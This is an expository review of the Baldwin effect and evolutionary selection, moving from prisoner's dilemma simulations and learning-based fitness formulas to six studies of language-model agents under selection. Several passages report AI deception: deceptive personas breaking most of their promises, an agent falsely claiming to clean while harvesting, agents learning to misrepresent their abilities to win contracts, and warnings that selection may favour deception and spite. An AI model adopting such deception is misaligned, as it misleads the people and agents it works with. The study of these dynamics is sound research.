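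Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita looked for the Baldwin effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Experience could change their agents' strategies, and the degree of this plasticity could itself evolve. In the summary given by Nagoya University's *Baldwin Effect in Dynamic Environments*, strategies with enough plasticity spread first, and a population that had mostly defected became cooperative. A strategy with only modest plasticity, which did very well against other strategies, then replaced them.

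This resembles Smead and Zollman's finding that learners that look for the best reply spread at first and then decline. However, Suzuki and Arita's winning strategy kept some plasticity. Their simulations also differ from Hinton and Nowlan's in that the behaviour worth making innate isn't given in advance. Cooperation is advantageous in a repeated game only if enough partners reciprocate, and in Suzuki and Arita's simulations it became common only after plastic strategies had spread.

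The result also holds when agents meet only some of the others. Suzuki and Arita (2002), in *The Effect of the Spatial Locality on the Baldwin Effect*, placed agents on a grid and varied how far away their partners and their competitors for space could be. Cooperation became established in almost all the experiments, but the evolution of plasticity depended heavily on both distances, especially when both were small.

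*The Baldwin effect under spatial isolation and autonomous reproduction* (2006) argues that the cause of the rise and fall is unclear. It changes several features of Arita and Suzuki's model, including a bias caused by noise. In its simulations, defectors without plasticity exploited the plastic agents.

### When offspring inherit what their parents learned

If a child of one of Hinton and Nowlan's successful agents copied all its parent's connections, including the learned ones, it would earn 20 from birth, however many open genes it had. Replacing a ? with a 1 would then bring no benefit, and learned behaviour would never become innate. Papaj's insects born with responses of 0.2 and 0.6 end their lives at 0.998 and 0.999. If their offspring inherited these final responses, the whole population would improve in one generation without any selection, and the innate difference would no longer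 matter.

Genes don't transmit learned behaviour in this way, but culture can, and so can programs that copy one another. Paenke and colleagues note that learned behaviour, once inherited, may be out of date if the environment changes quickly. Rogers's imitators have the same weakness.

In *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021) study a simple form of such inheritance. An agent chooses action x with probability π(x) and then has f(x) offspring on average. Its descendants keep a record of their ancestors' actions and, after a number of generations, shift their own probabilities towards the frequencies in the record. They don't need to know which actions worked, because ancestors that chose badly left fewer descendants, so the surviving records contain more of the good actions.

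If the environment is constant, the record is long and the descendants adopt its frequencies completely, the new probabilities are

π(x)f(x)/⟨f⟩,

where ⟨f⟩ is the average number of offspring under the old probabilities. This is the replicator equation for separate generations, applied to the actions of one lineage.

The geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem says that selection raises the average number of offspring by the variance between individuals, divided by the average. Nakashima and Kobayashi extend it to learning. Let λ = ln⟨f⟩ be the growth rate of a population that uses a given strategy. One round of learning raises it by

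Δλ = ln(⟨f²⟩/⟨f⟩²) = ln(1 + Var(f)/⟨f⟩²).

An agent gains more from learning when the actions in its repertoire differ more in success, relative to their average success. The variance that matters here is between one agent's actions, not between agents.

For example, suppose one action yields four offspring and the other yields one. If an agent chooses each half the time, the average is 2.5 and the variance is 2.25, so the formula gives a gain of ln 1.36, or about 0.31. The lineage moves to choosing the better action 80% of the time, which raises the average to 3.4, or 1.36 times 2.5. The next round raises the average by a factor of only 1.12. An agent that always takes the same action learns nothing, so there is a trade-off between doing well now and finding out what works.

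In a changing environment, the formula has a second term that measures the gain from spreading choices over actions that suit different conditions. When records are short, chance makes the frequencies unreliable and reduces the gain, but small learning steps limit the loss.

Nakashima and Kobayashi tested such small steps, taken every generation, in a simulation with three environments, one occurring 60% of the time and the others 20% each. An agent had four offspring if its action matched the environment and one otherwise. Growth rose faster with this kind of learning than with two kinds of random mutation. The most successful lineage came to choose the action for the most common environment 92% of the time, close to the optimal 87%. In this model, each generation's environment is independent of the last. If conditions tended to persist, agents might do better by giving extra weight to what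 their own parent did.

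## Selection among language-model agents

An agent built on a language model consists of a model (a trained neural network) and a prompt (the text that sets the agent's task and sometimes its aims or character), and anyone can copy both exactly. A successful agent can therefore spread without offspring, and it can pass on strategies it has worked out as well as what it started with. Researchers have to decide whether the type is the model, the prompt, or a strategy that the model has written down, whereas with animals it is usually clear what offspring inherit.

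### What counts as a type

Two studies measure what different types of agent earn against one another and then calculate how selection would act on them. The types are defined by three aims given to one model in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) and by three personas given to one model in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026).

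Four other studies run a selection process, in which copies or variants of successful agents replace unsuccessful ones. The earliest is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses tournaments between models from different companies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who copy one another's choice of AI assistant. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) lets agents go bankrupt.

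| Study | Type | What spreads | Adaptation during a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Aim stated in the prompt | Nothing (calculated) | Agents rewrite their program ten times |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Persona stated in the prompt | Nothing (calculated) | Agents react to past moves and messages |
| Vallinder and Hughes | One-sentence strategy | The survivors' strategies, which new agents modify | Agents react to others' past donations |
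| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Model, or a classic strategy | Extra copies | Agents react to past moves |
| Willis and colleagues | Model plus attitude | Both together | Fixed code that reacts to the group |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompt | Rewritten copies | None |

The network does not change during play in any of the six, unlike the small models in the opponent-shaping experiment, which learned by reinforcement. An agent adapts only through the text it reads, such as the record of earlier moves. Whether this is learning depends on the definition, as it did for Tit For Tat, because a model that reads the history and picks a move follows one fixed, though very complicated, strategy for the whole game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents are the clearest learners because they write their strategy as a program, see how it did, and replace it.

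### Model lineages

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Dalla Riva proposes that the units of selection are whole trained models and their lineages, a lineage being a model and the successors that developers build from it. Training a single model corresponds to the development of one animal. Lineages reproduce when developers train a model further, use it to train a successor, or reuse its data and methods. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, similarly compares training to the growth of an organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive.

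According to Dalla Riva, a population of lineages is Darwinian if successors inherit much of their structure, lineages differ, and developers build more often on models that perform well as a whole. The replicator equation with mutation also requires that developers choose parent models in proportion to fitness and that a model's fitness not depend on which other models are common.

That last requirement rules out most of the games in the preceding sections, where a Hawk's success depends on the share of Doves. It fits a benchmark with fixed questions better than a market where agents interact. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible in controlled populations of tiny models than in commercial markets. In one such population, selection lowered the average error weakly but persistently over generations.

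Dalla Riva also describes a Baldwin effect. Models learn by predicting the next word, but developers choose which lineages to keep based on benchmarks, performance in use and user preferences. An ability that contributes little to predicting the next word, such as recognising a valid proof, can spread through this selection. The comparison with Baldwin is loose, because a successor that starts from its parent's network inherits what the parent learned, which Baldwin's organisms could not do.

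A user can copy someone else's prompt and run it on a different model, so Willis and colleagues treat the model and the attitude as two genes that mutate separately.

### Selection calculated from a payoff table

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's open-source games, players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The agents all use the open-weight model Kimi-K2. Payoff-seeking agents only try to maximise their score, cooperative agents try to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and deceptive agents have instructions to mislead where that helps. In each of ten stages, both agents in a pair write a program, and the programs play ten rounds of a game. The agents can inspect their opponent's latest program before they write the next.

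One game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, in the order of the first section's table. The other is the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

The agents learned from each other. Another language model judged the programs written from the second stage on and found that only 9.9% showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as agents settled on variants of Tit For Tat, while in the Coin Game they became more complicated. All three types generally earned the most against cooperative agents. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't earn much more than them.

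Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff-seeking agents take over from any mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents are both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix.

This is the two-level model, with the ten stages as the lifetime and the aim as the inherited type. The payoff table applies only to ten-stage lifetimes, so the types might rank differently over a hundred stages.

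Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Their neutral persona tries only to maximise its payoff, the benevolent one avoids deceiving or taking advantage of others, and the deceptive one misleads for its own benefit. Each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds without communication and 15 in which the agents could send a message every round. One action in ten, chosen at random, was switched to the opposite of what the agent intended, so agents could never be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

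With messages, neutral agents' chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones.

The next table shows average payoffs per round. These appear to come from the games with messages, because they are consistent with the selection result for that condition.

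| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every persona, so the replicator equation leads to a population made up only of them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues present this as a flow towards benevolent cooperators, but in their table a benevolent population earns 1.90 per agent, less than the 2.33 earned by a neutral one. The payoffs between these two personas form a prisoner's dilemma, with the benevolent persona in the role of the defector. When the two meet, the benevolent agent earns half a point more per round, so given the payoffs for each round, it must be the lone defector in ten percentage points more rounds than its partner. Selection acts on how agents behave rather than on the instructions that give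 a persona its name, and benevolent agents intended to cooperate only 33% of the time even with messages.

The result is also uncertain. A rare benevolent agent earns only 0.01 more than the neutral agents around it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled the games 2,000 times to check how much their conclusions depended on which games they happened to observe. With messages, the benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resampled tables. Without messages, the neutral population was stable in 86% and the deceptive one in 26%. This check accounts for chance variation in the games but not for the choice of model or the wording of the personas.

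The same personas behaved differently in a four-player game, where each agent either harvests apples or cleans up the pollution that stops apples from growing. With messages, a lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round while the others earned 1.38 each. Without messages, it earned 3.76 and they earned 2.14. The others cannot exclude a cheat from the harvest. In half of the messages it sent in rounds when it harvested, the deceptive agent suggested that it was cleaning.

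A deceiver that outscores its hosts cannot necessarily invade, but the gap here is so large that it probably can. No group with a lone newcomer averaged more than 2.9 per member, so a group of four benevolent agents would have to average more than twice that to keep a deceiver out.

### Selection that takes place

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment with models that are now old. Twelve agents play a donor game, in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so an agent can't repay a partner directly, but a donor sees how the recipient treated its last partner, and up to two steps further back. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and modify the strategies to make their own. This continues for ten generations, and all agents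 in a run use the same model.

Only populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and donations fell among GPT-4o agents. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude populations became more cooperative in three of five runs. The first generation gave away on average 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. This looks like bistability with a threshold near 50%, though five runs are too few to establish one.

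Claude populations did even better when donors could also spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Gemini agents used this option in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources.

Vallinder and Hughes can't say how much of the rise in cooperation was due to selection. More generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run and in two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation among Claude agents could therefore have risen because Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive.

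Payne and Alloui-Cros held seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most started with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models. The chance that a match ended after any round was 10%, 25% or 75%, and the agents knew which. After each of five phases, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its relative score (its average score per move divided by the mean over strategies) and rounded the result to whole agents. The table shows the tournaments with the newer models, gemini-2.5-flash from Google and gpt-4o-mini from OpenAI.

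| Chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI's model cooperated | OpenAI copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

The last row agrees with the theory of repeated games. Two Tit For Tat players average 3 points per move however long they play. A defector who meets Tit For Tat averages 1.4 if the chance of the match ending after each move is 10%, 2 if it is 25% and 4 if it is 75%. Defecting against a reciprocator therefore scores higher than cooperating only in very short matches. Gemini changed its behaviour accordingly, but OpenAI's model did not. The only other survivor was a version of Tit For Tat that starts by defecting.

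The absence of change at 25% is harder to interpret, because a strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Rounding removes smaller differences, which would accumulate under the replicator equation. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each of their four main tournaments only once, with matches of random length. Their final tournament included models from three companies, a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. It ended with five copies of Claude 3 Haiku, six of Gemini and three of OpenAI's model, although all three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves.

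Such rankings may change as new models replace old ones. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once. It finds that the best ways to restore cooperation are binding contracts and letting agents delegate their decisions to a third party. Both change the payoffs between types, so they would also change which types selection favours.

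### Hundreds of simulated users

Willis and colleagues use much larger populations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each to write strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude and turn them into code. Each of 512 simulated users has a model and an attitude, and draws a strategy from the matching set. The code is fixed, so the strategies react to how many others cooperated but do not learn.

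In every generation, users play four games in random groups. Each user then picks another at random and may copy its model and attitude. The probability of copying follows the switching formula of Couto's learners with β = 1, except that the user compares the other user's payoff with its own, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If users 1 and 2 have scaled payoffs π₁ and π₂, the probability that user 1 copies user 2, minus the probability of the reverse, is tanh((π₂ − π₁)/2), which is close to half the payoff difference. The process therefore follows the replicator equation at about half speed, with some randomness and occasional mutations of the model or attitude.

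The three games are social dilemmas. In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a common resource that regrows unless they take too much. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

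| Game | Group size | Users with the collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Selfish assistants dominate in large groups, and everyone does badly. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them, by chance, contain only collective users, who then do well enough for others to copy them. If half the users are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four and almost no groups of 64. Small groups also give users a stronger incentive to contribute. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

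Without selection, each attitude would average 50% and each model 33%, because mutation favours none of them. The 56% in the common resource game is therefore barely above chance. Selection in that game acted mainly on the model, and Gemini users made up 84% of the population, almost evenly divided between the two attitudes. Gemini's selfish strategies maintained the resource well enough in groups of four that the attitude mattered little. In large groups playing the other two games, most users ended up with the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini.

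Willis and colleagues found that larger groups carried more risk at other strengths of selection too, although the exact results changed. They intend the simulation to show where imitation would lead, not how soon a real population would get there.

### Separating selection from rewriting

Pilgrim and colleagues use two markets to test directly for the problem that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts, answer the same arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and receives 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token of output costs 1. When an agent goes bankrupt, the model rewrites the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a new agent.

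The agents don't know the payment rule, receive no feedback and remember nothing, so they can't learn or plan. A third condition has no money. In each round, two random agents disappear, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replace them. Any trend in this condition must come from how the model rewrites prompts, or from chance.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original lineages left at the end |
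|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in one market and use no more than 100 tokens in the other. At the start, the average agent lost a little over 200 units per round in both.

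Prompts in the first market came to include instructions to work carefully and step by step, while prompts in the second included "You are a silent calculator". The second market did not penalise wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed because agents that write out less of their working make more mistakes. Among all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. In the model of learning robots, selection shifted the average policy in proportion to its covariance with reward. The same relationship applies here, so a trait that has no effect on payoff still changes if it is correlated with one that does.

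Accuracy rose by 29 points in the third condition, which had no selection. With ten runs this could be chance, but it could also mean that the model tends to make prompts more elaborate. Without this control, a reader might have credited selection with the entire 57-point rise in the market with fines. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than without selection, but token use was not, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the longer answers in that market to selection.

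The control probably overstates the effect of rewriting in the market with fines, which replaced an average of only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the control. The market that charged for tokens replaced agents as often as the control did, but its accuracy and token use both moved in the opposite direction from the control's. This result is the clearest evidence in the six studies that selection changed a population of language-model agents. A similar control for Vallinder and Hughes's experiment would let a random half of each generation survive.

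The market does not test the game-theoretic part of the theory, because agents interact only by competing to be copied, and what an agent earns doesn't depend on who else is in the population. The market also involves only one model doing one task.

Learning can produce undesirable traits without selection among agents. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent changed its own behavior, so the deception could arise without spreading through a population.

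### Selection on agents in use

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts similar pressures on the agents people use, since developers and users replace those that perform badly. Networks, software and prompts can change much faster than genes, so adaptation could be quick. The paper warns in particular that selecting agents by their performance relative to others could favour aggression, deception and spite.

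The choice of criterion matters in the donation game, where a developer who kept whichever agent beat its opponent would always choose a defector over a copying learner, even in games long enough for copying learners to spread under selection. The report leaves open whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict. Its main experimental example is Vallinder and Hughes's study, but the report puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini, the reverse of the original paper's order.

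Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warn of uncontrolled evolution among AI systems, but Maarten Boudry replies that such systems are "domesticated, not feral". Pilgrim and colleagues cite this disagreement as a reason to collect experimental evidence.

The six studies don't settle whether selection operates among language-model agents in use. Four of them observe selection, but the experimenters wrote the rules for who survived or whom to copy. None uses records of which models or prompts people adopt. Willis and colleagues assume that users can see how satisfied others are and switch accordingly, and they leave out brand loyalty and switching costs. Observing selection among agents in use would require data on how common each model or prompt is over time and how well it serves its users. It would also require a way to tell whether people switched because of performance or for another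 reason, such as price or a developer withdrawing a model.
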